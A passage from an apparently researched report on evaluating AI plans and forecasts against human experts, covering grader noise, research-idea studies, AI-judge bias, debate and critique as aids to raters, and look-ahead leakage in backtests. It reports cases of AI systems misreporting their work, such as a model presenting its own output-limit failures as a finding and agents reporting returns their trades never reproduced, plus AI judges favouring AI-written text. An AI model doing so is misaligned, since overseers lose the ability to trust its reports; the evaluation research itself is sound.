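Agreement between two experts who graded the same GDPval output averaged 71%, and agreement between the automated grader and experts was 66%. OpenAI scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0 if the grader preferred the person's, and 0.5 for a tie, and defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two verdicts. If one grader called a tie and the other picked a winner, that counted as half an agreement.

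A simplified case shows what such a figure means for accuracy. Suppose one of two answers is really better, ties are not allowed, and each expert picks the better answer with probability p, independently of the other expert. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71,

which gives p ≈ 0.82. If an AI system really does better work on 90% of tasks, the experts will credit it with

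0.90 × 0.82 + 0.10 × 0.18 ≈ 76%.

Grading errors pull every win rate towards 50%, because the stronger side has more wins that graders can mistakenly give to the other side. A system that was actually better on 10% of tasks would get a win rate of about 24%.

On the same assumptions, the automated grader picks the better answer only about 75% of the time, so the difference between it and the experts is larger than the five points between 71% and 66%. Using more experts per task would help. A majority vote of three would be right about 92% of the time, and the true 90% would then be measured as about 83%.

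With p at 0.82, even a system that was better on every task would score only 82%. GPT-5.5's reported score of 84.9% is higher, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong in its case. OpenAI's figure counts ties as well as wins, which would raise it. Experts may also agree more often when one product is plainly better.

But experts may also make the same mistakes as one another. Suppose that on 20% of tasks the worse answer looks more professional, and every expert picks the answer that looks more professional. The experts would always agree, but they would be wrong on that 20% of tasks, and a majority vote would not correct those errors. To find shared errors like these, someone has to carry out the work and see what happens.

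### Research ideas before and after execution

Two linked studies compared research ideas from humans and AI. The first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), compared ideas from 49 researchers in natural language processing with ideas from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher had ten days to write one proposal, for $300 and the chance of a $1,000 bonus. The AI system read related papers and generated 4,000 rough ideas on each of seven topics. Only about 200 per topic were distinct, and the system ranked these by comparing them in pairs.

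The human and AI proposals followed the same template and covered the same mix of topics. A language model rewrote them all in one style, and one of the researchers checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts trying to tell the rewritten human and AI ideas apart were right half the time, no better than guessing. Then 79 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 298 reviews with scores from 1 to 10.

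The AI's top-ranked ideas scored significantly higher for novelty than the human ideas, averaging 5.62 against 4.86. The overall scores, 4.83 for the AI and 4.69 for the humans, did not differ significantly. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the AI's ideas were selected from thousands while 37 of the 49 researchers came up with theirs on the spot. On average, the researchers ranked their submission in the top 43% of their own past ideas, which is close to the middle. Reviewers also seemed to give feasibility little weight, since their overall scores had a correlation of 0.10 with feasibility and 0.85 with excitement.

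The second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without knowing whether it came from a human or an AI. Nineteen received human ideas and 24 received AI ideas. They had three months to carry out the idea and write a four-page paper on the results, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 reviewers then scored the papers and code, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

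| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Experts predicted each idea's effectiveness before the experiments and judged it from the results afterwards. The effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points for AI ideas and by 0.05 for human ideas. All four scores fell significantly more for AI ideas.

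After execution, the human ideas scored higher than the AI ideas on every measure, but the difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. It is significant on most measures when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but the reviews are not independent, because four or five reviewers read each paper. The data therefore support the conclusion that the AI's lead disappeared, but it remains unclear whether the human ideas were better.

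Luck in the choice of ideas explains some of the fall. The 24 AI ideas that people carried out had first averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all AI ideas in the full first study. The 19 human ideas had first averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 in the full study. Unusually high or low scores tend to move back toward the average when new reviewers rate the same thing. But even measured from the full study's averages, scores fell by about 1.4 points for the AI ideas and 0.3 for the human ideas.

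The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before execution, many reviewers assumed that the experiments would work. Afterwards they could see whether the method beat simpler ones, whether the comparison was fair and how much computing it needed. Some AI proposals also included plans that were hard to carry out. One relied on a dataset that did not exist, and six included studies with human evaluators, which the people doing the work replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. One of those six had impressed a reviewer because it planned to involve native speakers. Leaving out all six did not change the main result.

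Within each group, early ratings predicted later ones poorly. For effectiveness, the correlation was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ideas. For excitement, it was −0.32 among AI ideas and 0.21 among human ideas. With samples this small, all four figures are compatible with no relationship.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from mid-2024, and the ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models, so these studies are weak evidence about the quality of ideas from current systems. They are better evidence about expert ratings, since the reviewers were experienced researchers and AI progress has not made people better at foreseeing experimental results. A remaining limitation is that the final scores, given after the ideas were executed, were also expert ratings, though of work that included results.

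Another weakness of rating ideas on paper is that a reviewer who scores them one at a time would not notice if many were of the same kind. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) covers 11,683 published papers. The researchers gave nine models the titles and abstracts of a few earlier works behind each paper and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the ideas in the published papers. A laboratory that funded 20 such ideas would have a narrow programme. An AI model assigned the categories, after agreeing closely with two of the researchers on a sample. Some of the gap may reflect selection, because the human ideas had survived experiments and peer review and the models' ideas had not.

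In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) ran a blind test with 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained an idea that researchers had carried out, usually after revising it in light of evidence, and an untested rewrite. A judge who saw only the final text preferred the untested version in ten pairs. Some of those choices may have been correct, since nobody knows how the rewrites would have turned out. But the text alone did not convey what the researchers had learned from doing the work.

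### Business plans

Trying out a company strategy takes far longer than 100 hours, so studies of AI and strategy have relied heavily on ratings. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) used material from a start-up accelerator and a start-up competition, and found that language models could write and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. Both comparisons relied on human opinion, since the study measured how evaluators received the plans and how closely the AI's evaluations matched people's.

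*Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models and human experts ranked two sets of 60 business models, one written by AI and the other entered by people in a competition. Individual AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many evaluations from different language models and prompts tended to resemble the experts' rankings.

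This result is plausible because combining evaluations cancels random errors. It is also useful, since a company that trusts its experts could use an AI panel to screen hundreds of proposals cheaply. But it doesn't show whether the experts or the AI can tell which businesses will succeed, and agreement between them is only weak evidence that either can.

Suppose experts' ratings have a correlation of e with later success, and the AI's ratings have a correlation of c with the experts'. The AI's correlation with success can then be anything in the range

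ce ± √((1 − c²)(1 − e²)).

If e is 0.3 and c is 0.9, a very close match, the range runs from −0.15 to 0.69. The AI could be much better than the experts at spotting successful businesses, or slightly worse than chance. An agreement score counts every departure from the experts as a mistake, so it can't distinguish these two cases as outcome data can. A tournament on Kickstarter fundraising campaigns has since provided some outcome data.

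### Different standards and noisy experts

Experts may also disagree because they want different things from a decision. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges and to students. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

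The federal judges' decisions depended on sympathy for the defendant and hardly on precedent. GPT-4o's decisions, like the students', depended on precedent and hardly on sympathy. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked.

Whether GPT-4o did better or worse than the judges depends on what an appeal judge should do. Someone who thinks judges should apply precedent whoever the defendant is would prefer GPT-4o's decisions, while someone who thinks experienced judges rightly temper the rules in hard cases would think it decided like a beginner. GPT-4o is an old model and a newer one might decide differently, but evaluators would still need a standard for judging its decisions.

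The economists and public health officers on the ministry's panel may have different aims. If the ministry averaged their scores, the ranking of the plans would depend on how many of each it had invited. Asking every panel member to rate both plans once for total health gained and again for fairness, and reporting the two results separately, would be more informative.

Experts disagree a good deal even when they share written criteria. In 2021 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees reached different decisions on 23% of these papers. Most of the papers were easy rejections for both committees, so the disagreement rate was higher among accepted papers.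 If each committee accepts 23 of every 100 papers and they disagree on 23, each rejects about half the papers the other accepts. The researchers estimated that rerunning the review process would change about half the list of accepted papers.

Ideas without results seem harder still to judge. In their first study, Si and colleagues used half the reviewers to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked those choices against the other half. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Using the same measure, the researchers reported agreement of 66.0% for NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for a set of papers submitted to another AI conference in 2024.

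The conference had run a similar experiment in 2014. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) followed up on the papers and found that reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations for accepted papers, and some correlation for rejected ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying strong ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's worth, but the result suggests that a panel may struggle to choose between two strong plans.

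### Errors that favour one side

Random disagreement pulls a comparison towards a draw, but an error that favours one side can reverse the result.

Polished presentation is an obvious source of such errors. In GDPval, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a longer prompt with instructions to check its work, mostly for layout faults such as cut-off text and unreadable charts. The prompt removed black squares that had appeared in more than half of the model's PDF files, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of that gain was deserved, since a client can't use a report full of black squares. But a ministry choosing between prevention programmes would not want typesetting to influence its decision. Rewriting every proposal in one style, as Si and colleagues did, removes some of the difference in polish but leaves in attractive promises, such as the studies with native speakers that nobody could afford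 to run.

Good writing can also hide a mistake in the underlying work. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues noticed the error, but a rater who saw only a well-written summary might have accepted the finding. Similarly, code can pass every automatic test and still fail when an experienced programmer reviews it.

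Expert ratings can also undervalue a system that is better than its raters. An expert who cannot follow an argument beyond a certain depth will choose between a good plan and an excellent one almost at random, because the two will look alike. An unfamiliar plan may even look wrong. In 2016, professional commentators at first suspected that the program AlphaGo had made a mistake with its 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. They learned otherwise within hours, when AlphaGo won. A panel that rejected the better prevention programme because it looked wrong might never learn of its mistake.

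In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed with each other most about the weakest models, whose work was easy to distinguish from a professional's, and less about the models closest to human level. The 71% agreement rate is an average over all the models, so it probably overstates how reliable the grading was for models near human level, where the comparison mattered most.

Replacing the experts with AI judges saves time but introduces bias. OpenAI built its automated grader on GPT-5, and the grader's weaker agreement with experts on work by OpenAI's own models fits earlier evidence that models favour text they have written themselves. The preference also extends to text by other models. In *AI–AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between products, academic papers and films described by either people or AI, and the models consistently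 tended to choose the ones described by AI. A judge with that tendency, comparing plans by officials and an AI system, would favour the AI system for reasons unrelated to the substance of the plans.

AI judges did poorly on research ideas too. In the first study by Si and colleagues, five automatic judges matched the human reviewers' choice of strong and weak ideas between 43% and 53% of the time. Newer models may well do better than these, which date from 2024. But Si and colleagues warn that higher agreement would not prove that AI judges assess quality well, because a judge can be very consistent while relying on features unrelated to quality.

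### Helping the raters

The main response to these problems is to give raters help from AI. When an AI system writes a plan that is too complex for an expert to check, another AI system may be able to point out the plan's flaws. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them, in the hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one.

Debate between AI models has helped judges answer more accurately in some tests. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about stories that the debating models could quote from but the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one. Debate also raised the accuracy of weaker AI models acting as judges from 48% to 76%. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate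 Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19 on which people already had strong opinions. Judges who heard two AI systems argue opposite sides were about 10% more accurate than those who heard a single AI adviser.

A simpler approach is to have a model write a critique. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to find errors in code. For code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases. The model also reported problems that did not exist, but people working with it made fewer false reports than the model alone.

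All these tests used questions or code with errors that researchers could confirm. That allowed them to measure whether the help worked, and it is probably part of the reason it did, because a debater could point to a sentence in the story and a critic to a line of code. In a debate about the ministry's two programmes, the models could also expose a double-counted patient or a missing cost. But if they disagreed about whether smokers in poor districts would visit a clinic, they would have no passage to quote. Access to more documents may not be enough. When Li and Chen let their judge search for related material, it still preferred some untested rewrites to the ideas that researchers had carried out.

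Assisted rating therefore looks most useful for eliminating bad plans. It also has to help the panel equally with plans by officials and by AI. The ministry could test this by planting the same flaws in both. If the panel, with the critic's help, found 80% of the flaws in the officials' plans and 60% of those in the AI's, the ministry would at least know that the panel's ratings favour the AI for that sort of flaw.

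### Correcting for a weak rating

Suppose that a panel has no such bias, but its ratings are only loosely related to results. Let d be the AI's true average advantage over the officials, in standard deviations of the results, and let r be the correlation between ratings and results among each side's plans. If the author of a plan affects its rating only through how well the plan would work, the expected advantage in the ratings, in standard deviations of the ratings, is

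r × d.

If expert ratings correlate with results at r = 0.3, a true advantage of 0.5 standard deviations in results shrinks to 0.15 in the ratings, because most of the variation in ratings comes from things unrelated to results. A study would need about 63 plans from each side for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5, but about 700 from each side for a difference of 0.15.

If the ministry knows that r is 0.3, it can divide the measured 0.15 by 0.3 to recover 0.5, but the division also enlarges any bias. If better writing adds 0.15 to the AI's average rating, a comparison between equally good sets of plans will show an advantage of 0.15, which the division will turn into 0.5. In the second study by Si and colleagues, the AI ideas led by 1.17 points on effectiveness ratings before execution. Dividing by 0.3 would have more than tripled that lead, which disappeared when people tried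 the ideas.

The correction also fails if ratings predict results better for one side than for the other, and there is good reason to expect this. Experts have learned from years of reading human proposals which features go with success. A detailed budget, for example, may suggest that the author has thought carefully about how to run the programme. An AI system can attach a detailed budget to any plan, good or bad, so the expert can infer much less from it.

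In the following example, zero stands for an ordinary past plan, which the panel would rate the same whoever wrote it. All figures are in standard deviations, and each side's average rating is its average result multiplied by its correlation.

| | Average result | Correlation of ratings with results | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' plans | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| AI's plans | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

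The AI's plans are better by 0.5, but the panel rates them lower by 0.15. If the ministry divides the rating difference by the average correlation of 0.3, it will wrongly conclude that the AI's plans are worse by 0.5.

To avoid this, the ministry would have to measure the correlation between ratings and results separately for each side, by carrying out a random sample of plans from both. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.5 with reasonable confidence would take about 80 executed plans from each side, so the 43 projects in the second study were too few. For research ideas that need 100 hours each, this would take about 16,000 hours of work, which a large laboratory could manage. Testing ten-year national health programmes this way would mean carrying out 160 of them.

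## Testing AI on past events

In a backtest, a system judges past cases as if it did not know how they turned out. Backtests are useful because nobody will carry out 160 ten-year programmes to test a rating method, but governments and companies have already carried out thousands of programmes and strategies, and many of the results are known.

In a backtest, a researcher picks a past date, say 1 March 2015, and gives the AI system only documents published before then. The system answers a question that was open at the time, such as how likely a country's smoking rate was to fall below 15% by 2025, and the researcher scores the answer against what happened. Ideally, researchers would ask about the future and wait for the outcome, but that can take months or years (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*). A backtest gives a score the same day,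 and researchers can run next year's system on the same questions.

The score is valid only if the system has no information from after the chosen date. Access to such information is called look-ahead leakage. It makes an AI system seem better at forecasting than it is, and gives it an unfair advantage over people who made their forecasts at the time.

### How later information gets in

When a test includes only questions that have already been settled, a question's inclusion can reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if a researcher already had the answer in 2025, it had to be no. One dataset of questions settled between June 2023 and January 2024 asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Only a yes could have settled that question so early. Paleka and colleagues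 found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset had settled early, and that at least 10% of those in another were trivial for anyone who knew they had been settled by August 2024.

These shares are small, but so are many differences between forecasters. A system that answered 10% of the questions perfectly for this reason and had a Brier score of 0.20 on the rest would score 0.18 overall. Researchers can prevent this by using only questions for which they could have confirmed any possible answer by now. That rule excludes many long-range questions, including the Sudan question until 2036.

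Questions written after the event are also skewed by what the news reported. To get enough questions, researchers sometimes have a model turn later news reports into questions that somebody might have asked beforehand. But newspapers mostly report things that happened, often in detail that nobody would have thought to ask about. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could use shortcuts to answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the same dataset correctly. News-based questions also neglect companies that have closed, because reporters stop writing about them. A set of past strategies chosen from business news would probably neglect those companies too.

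Web search adds further leaks because search engines enforce date limits badly. Owners update old pages without changing the date, and sidebars show new headlines beside old articles. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. For a 2021 question about North Korean missile launches, Google's filter returned a database first published in 2017 that listed launches through 2023.

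El Lahib and colleagues had a model forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned an answer. With only leak-free pages, its Brier score was 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. With pages that contained strong or complete leaks, it scored 0.11. The effect would be smaller on an ordinary set of questions, since the researchers selected questions whose search results contained the answer.

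Even if every old page were unchanged, the search engine's rankings would still reflect what later turned out to matter. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. They could not prove that later events had caused this ranking, but the ranking would give a useful hint to a system forecasting from 2018.

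A model's training text may cover the event it is tested on. Developers usually publish a training cutoff, the date when that text is supposed to end, but they do not guarantee it. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and normally gave no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly stated that President Biden had met Xi Jinping on 15 November. It may have guessed, since press reports in October had discussed a November visit. Paleka and colleagues advise testing only on events from at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or from after the model's release.

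That advice is sound, but following it removes much of the reason for backtesting strategy. Researchers can cleanly test a model released this summer only on events since then. A clean test on ten-year results would require a model whose training ended ten years ago.

### Telling a model to ignore what happened

The easiest way to try to stop a current model from using its knowledge of later events is to tell it to answer as if it were still 2015. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested such instructions with nine models and about 470 settled questions. Without the instructions, the models did much better on events from before their training cutoffs than on later ones. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of that gap overall, with the largest reduction for business questions (91%) and the smallest for politics and geopolitics (33%).

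The earlier questions might have been easier, so the researchers compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. Those events fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek had a Brier score of 0.136, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions later than both cutoffs, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21, so DeepSeek was not the better forecaster in general.

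Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem. Models trained for extended reasoning had larger gaps than the others, yet 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) explains that instructions to ignore later events work fairly well when a question asks directly for the forbidden fact, but much less well when the fact is only causally related to the question. Strategy questions are usually of the second kind. For example, when a model is asked in a 2019 backtest whether to expand a chain of cinemas, its training on later text could influence the answer even if it never mentions the pandemic.

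Memorization is stronger for some events than others. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models, without search, on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a probability. Claude Opus 4.1, with a stated cutoff of March 2025, had a Brier score of 0.211 on events up to the end of 2024 and a slightly better 0.183 on events after June 2025, which it could not have memorized. The two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty. But heavily traded events, which tend to be the famous ones, were relatively hard for the models only after the cutoff, which suggests that memorization had helped with the earlier ones. Since the mergers and national policies that people most want to backtest are famous too, leakage is likely to be worst for them.

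### Remedies and what they cost

The most thorough remedy is to train a model only on old text. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each on about 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text collected by its cutoff. They also built the question-and-answer examples for the final stage of training from each year's documents, because examples written by a modern model could have introduced later facts.

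Each model took about 2,000 hours of computing on an A100, a type of data-centre chip, which many universities could afford. The models' limited ability is a bigger drawback. They have 1.3 billion parameters, and the three whose results Yan and colleagues highlight scored 23% to 24% on a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, where guessing among the four options gives 25%. Larger dated models exist, including Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on text from before 1930, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). None of them is nearly as capable as a current leading system, so a dated model's advice on a 2015 health strategy would be weak evidence about the advice a ministry could get today.

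Researchers can also keep the strong model and measure how much it has memorized. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, with no news, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day or whether the answer was unknown. They measured recall as the combined probability the model assigned to "up" and "down". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares soared after news of a government loan, the model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

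The researchers then had the model forecast share prices from headlines and checked whether its forecasts were more accurate where recall was higher. A rise of one standard deviation in recall strengthened the link between forecasts and next-day returns by about 32% of its usual size. The pattern disappeared in 2024, after the model's cutoff, as expected if memorization caused it. The test needs little compute and no retraining, but it requires access to the model's answer probabilities. It can show that a backtest is contaminated, but it does not recover the forecast the model would have made without the contamination.

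Researchers can also hide names, dates and figures so that a model cannot recognize the case, but *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) shows that this can remove useful information. A plan to lay off 10,000 people may be a bad sign at a struggling retailer and a good one at a profitable technology company, but the two announcements look the same once the names and numbers are removed. Wu, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of company earnings calls from after its training cutoff and estimate the risk of a credit downgrade. The model could not have memorized the outcomes, yet hiding the details still made its predictions worse. A researcher who saw scores fall in an ordinary backtest could therefore think that hiding the details had removed leakage, when it had actually removed useful information. The ministry would have the same problem if it hid the country and decade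 of an old anti-smoking programme, because good advice depends on how many people smoked and what they could afford.

Researchers can prevent leaks through search by freezing the set of documents that models can search. For *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) stored about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments and let models read only those posted before the date of the forecast. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of nine models on 216 Polymarket questions. The largest improvement was from 0.234 to 0.179.

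The documents in this test were clean, but the questions probably favour events that Reddit users expected. Ye and colleagues kept a question only if an automated check found strong evidence in the archive for the side that turned out to be right. The forecasts were also made as of the day before each market closed, which is very different from judging a ten-year plan.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) combines a frozen archive with the live web. Its 287 questions are set on 1 July 2026 and cover topics such as economic statistics and product launches. A model that saw neither the question nor the answer checked each web page for information from after that date. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages, including some legitimate ones whose date was unclear. Retrieval improved the scores of all eight models tested. The researchers acknowledge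 that people or models who could see the outcomes wrote some of the questions, so this test too may contain some leakage.

Filters also miss things. In an audit of 10,000 search results that had passed a filter, *OracleProto* (2026) found that 1.37% still stated a fact from after the cutoff. If such leaks were independent, a system that read 50 results would have an even chance of meeting at least one, since

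1 − (1 − 0.0137)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.50.

Many of these facts would have no bearing on the question, but a single relevant one can settle it.

### What leakage was worth in trading

Finance has the longest experience with backtests, and it measures results in money. Even so, *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that only 26.8% of 164 papers on language models in finance acknowledged look-ahead bias. Just 1.2% discussed survivorship bias, which comes from testing only on companies that lasted. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) shows how large survivorship bias can be. Equal investments in 56 of today's large companies would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracked the S&P 500, but an investor in 2020 could not have known which companies would be on today's list.

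Wang also measured the effect of a few hours of leakage by testing a simple rule for buying shares after good company news and betting against them after bad news. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule gained 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the backtest traded on them at prices set before they were published. When Wang used each headline's actual release time and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.

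Estimates of how much memorization inflates backtest results vary. Yan and colleagues had their dated models classify 61,290 sets of headlines as good or bad for a company's shares. A portfolio built on the judgments of models trained only on earlier years had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20. (The Sharpe ratio divides the average return above that of a safe investment by how much returns vary, so higher is better.) Using the 2024 model for every year raised the ratio by about 14%, to 3.65. Larger models memorize more, so their backtests may be inflated more.

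*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger drop when it tested five published trading systems, all running on GPT-4o. It compared their performance in two quarters of 2021, well before the model's cutoff, with two quarters of 2024, after it. The market rose by between 13% and 14% in both periods, but the systems' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later one. Other changes in the market could explain some of the fall, since the comparison used only one period on each side of the cutoff. But when the researchers altered or removed important news and prices from earlier periods, the systems left 69% to 82% of their predictions unchanged, which suggests they relied heavily on memorized outcomes.

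Live trading rules out leakage, but its results are mixed. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers two groups of AI traders, including 3,505 accounts that users had funded with real money and that traded cryptocurrency for 21 days. Neither group showed any skill at predicting which way prices would move. But *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that AI traders in live markets often beat buying and holding. *StockBench* (2025), which replayed a four-month period after the models' cutoffs, found that most models beat a buy-and-hold return of 0.4% and several returned more than 2%.

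Those leads are small compared with the differences that luck can produce. In Wang's leak-checked replays, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Across 91 runs of six models, none showed statistically significant skill once Wang had accounted for movements in the overall market and in types of shares. The models were mid-sized or small, so stronger ones might do better. None of these studies took a strategy that had done well in a backtest and traded it live with real money, which would most directly test how far backtests can be trusted.

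The difficulties remain when an AI system builds the backtest. In *FinCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), agents had to find out what strategy a simulated investor wanted, collect the data and run the backtest. The investor was satisfied in 23% of 150 sessions, but automatic checks found serious faults in every session. The trades an agent delivered never reproduced the returns it had reported.

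### Advice that nobody followed

Even if researchers eliminate every leak, a backtest can score only predictions of what happened. It cannot score advice to do something different, because nobody can observe what would have happened if people had followed it.

Imagine that in 2015 a company worth $20 billion bought a rival. An AI system that sees only the files from that year puts the chance that the merger will miss its savings target at 70%, and advises the board to reject it. In reality the board went ahead, the merger missed its target, and five years later the company was worth $17 billion. The prediction has a Brier score of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, which is good. The advice looks good too, but its value depends on what the company would have been worth without the merger:

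- If it would have stayed at $20 billion, following the advice would have saved $3 billion.
- If a larger competitor would have bought the rival and taken the company's customers, leaving it worth $13 billion, following the advice would have cost $4 billion.

The files, the prediction and its score are the same in both cases. Y(b) is missing here, as it was for the ministry, and a cleaner archive does not supply it.

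Testing the system on more mergers solves only part of the problem. Suppose it judges 100 past mergers, and the buyers' value rose by an average of 2% in the 60 it approves and fell by an average of 6% in the 40 it rejects. The system can evidently tell better mergers from worse ones. But the buyers in the 40 rejected mergers may have merged because they were already in trouble, and might have lost 10% without merging. The sample also has selective labels, since it leaves out every merger that a board turned down, including any that the system would have approved. If enough similar companies had turned down similar deals, researchers could use importance weighting to learn from their results, but this requires the overlap that strategies usually lack.

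Trading decisions are easier to backtest than merger decisions because a small investor's purchase hardly affects the price, so market data show what the investor would have earned on other shares. This let Wang compare each of the AI's decisions with another share chosen at random from the same sector on the same day. The AI's decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill. A merger changes the companies, their competitors and their customers, and no market data show what they would have done without it.

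When a strategy has several steps, the replay fails the first time the AI's decision differs from the one people made. If the AI rejects a merger that went ahead in 2015, the researcher has no suitable documents to show it for 2016, because every document from that year describes the combined company. To continue, someone would have to invent documents for a world in which the companies stayed separate, which would make the test a simulation.

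### Why people seldom sit the same test

A developer can exclude later outcomes from a model's training data by using only text that ends in 2015, but a manager cannot forget how a famous merger ended. Researchers therefore usually compare the AI's new answers with judgments that people made at the time, rather than giving both the same test on past events.

Ye and colleagues use the Polymarket price from the forecast date in this way, since it combines the views of many traders. But a Meehl-style comparison requires both sides to have comparable information, and here they did not. The models could read posts from 20 Reddit forums, while the traders could read anything they found. A model may have lost to the price despite judging well, because its evidence was poorer, or beaten it with the help of leaked information that no trader could have had.

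Wang, Wang and Deng gave their models broader sources and blocked known prediction-market sites so the models could not copy market prices. On the 54 questions with a Polymarket price, the leading models matched the market, and the best three scored slightly better. With so few questions, a slight lead is weak evidence that those three models forecast better than the traders.

The ministry could most naturally compare the AI's recommendations with those its officials wrote in 2015. But those officials had met pharmacists and doctors and knew things that never went into the files, and they may have adjusted their advice to what the minister of the day would accept. The ministry could instead give today's officials and the AI the same files on obscure programmes abroad, whose results the officials had never heard of, and ask both the same questions. Someone would still have to make sure that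 the model had not memorized the results.

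## Scoring live forecasts

Researchers can avoid the leaks that spoil backtests by asking people and AI systems about events that have not happened yet. If both answer the same questions at the same time, the result is close to a Meehl-style comparison, with the actual outcome as the criterion. These comparisons provide the most direct evidence on whether AI can match the best human forecasters, but they do not test whether good forecasters also make good decisions.

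### Rewarding honest probabilities

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a parliament will raise tobacco tax by June, and a 30% chance that regulators will approve a new vaccine by then. Parliament raises the tax, but the regulators do not approve the vaccine. The Brier score, the mean of the squared errors, is then

[(0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²] / 2 = (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065.

Perfect foresight would score 0.

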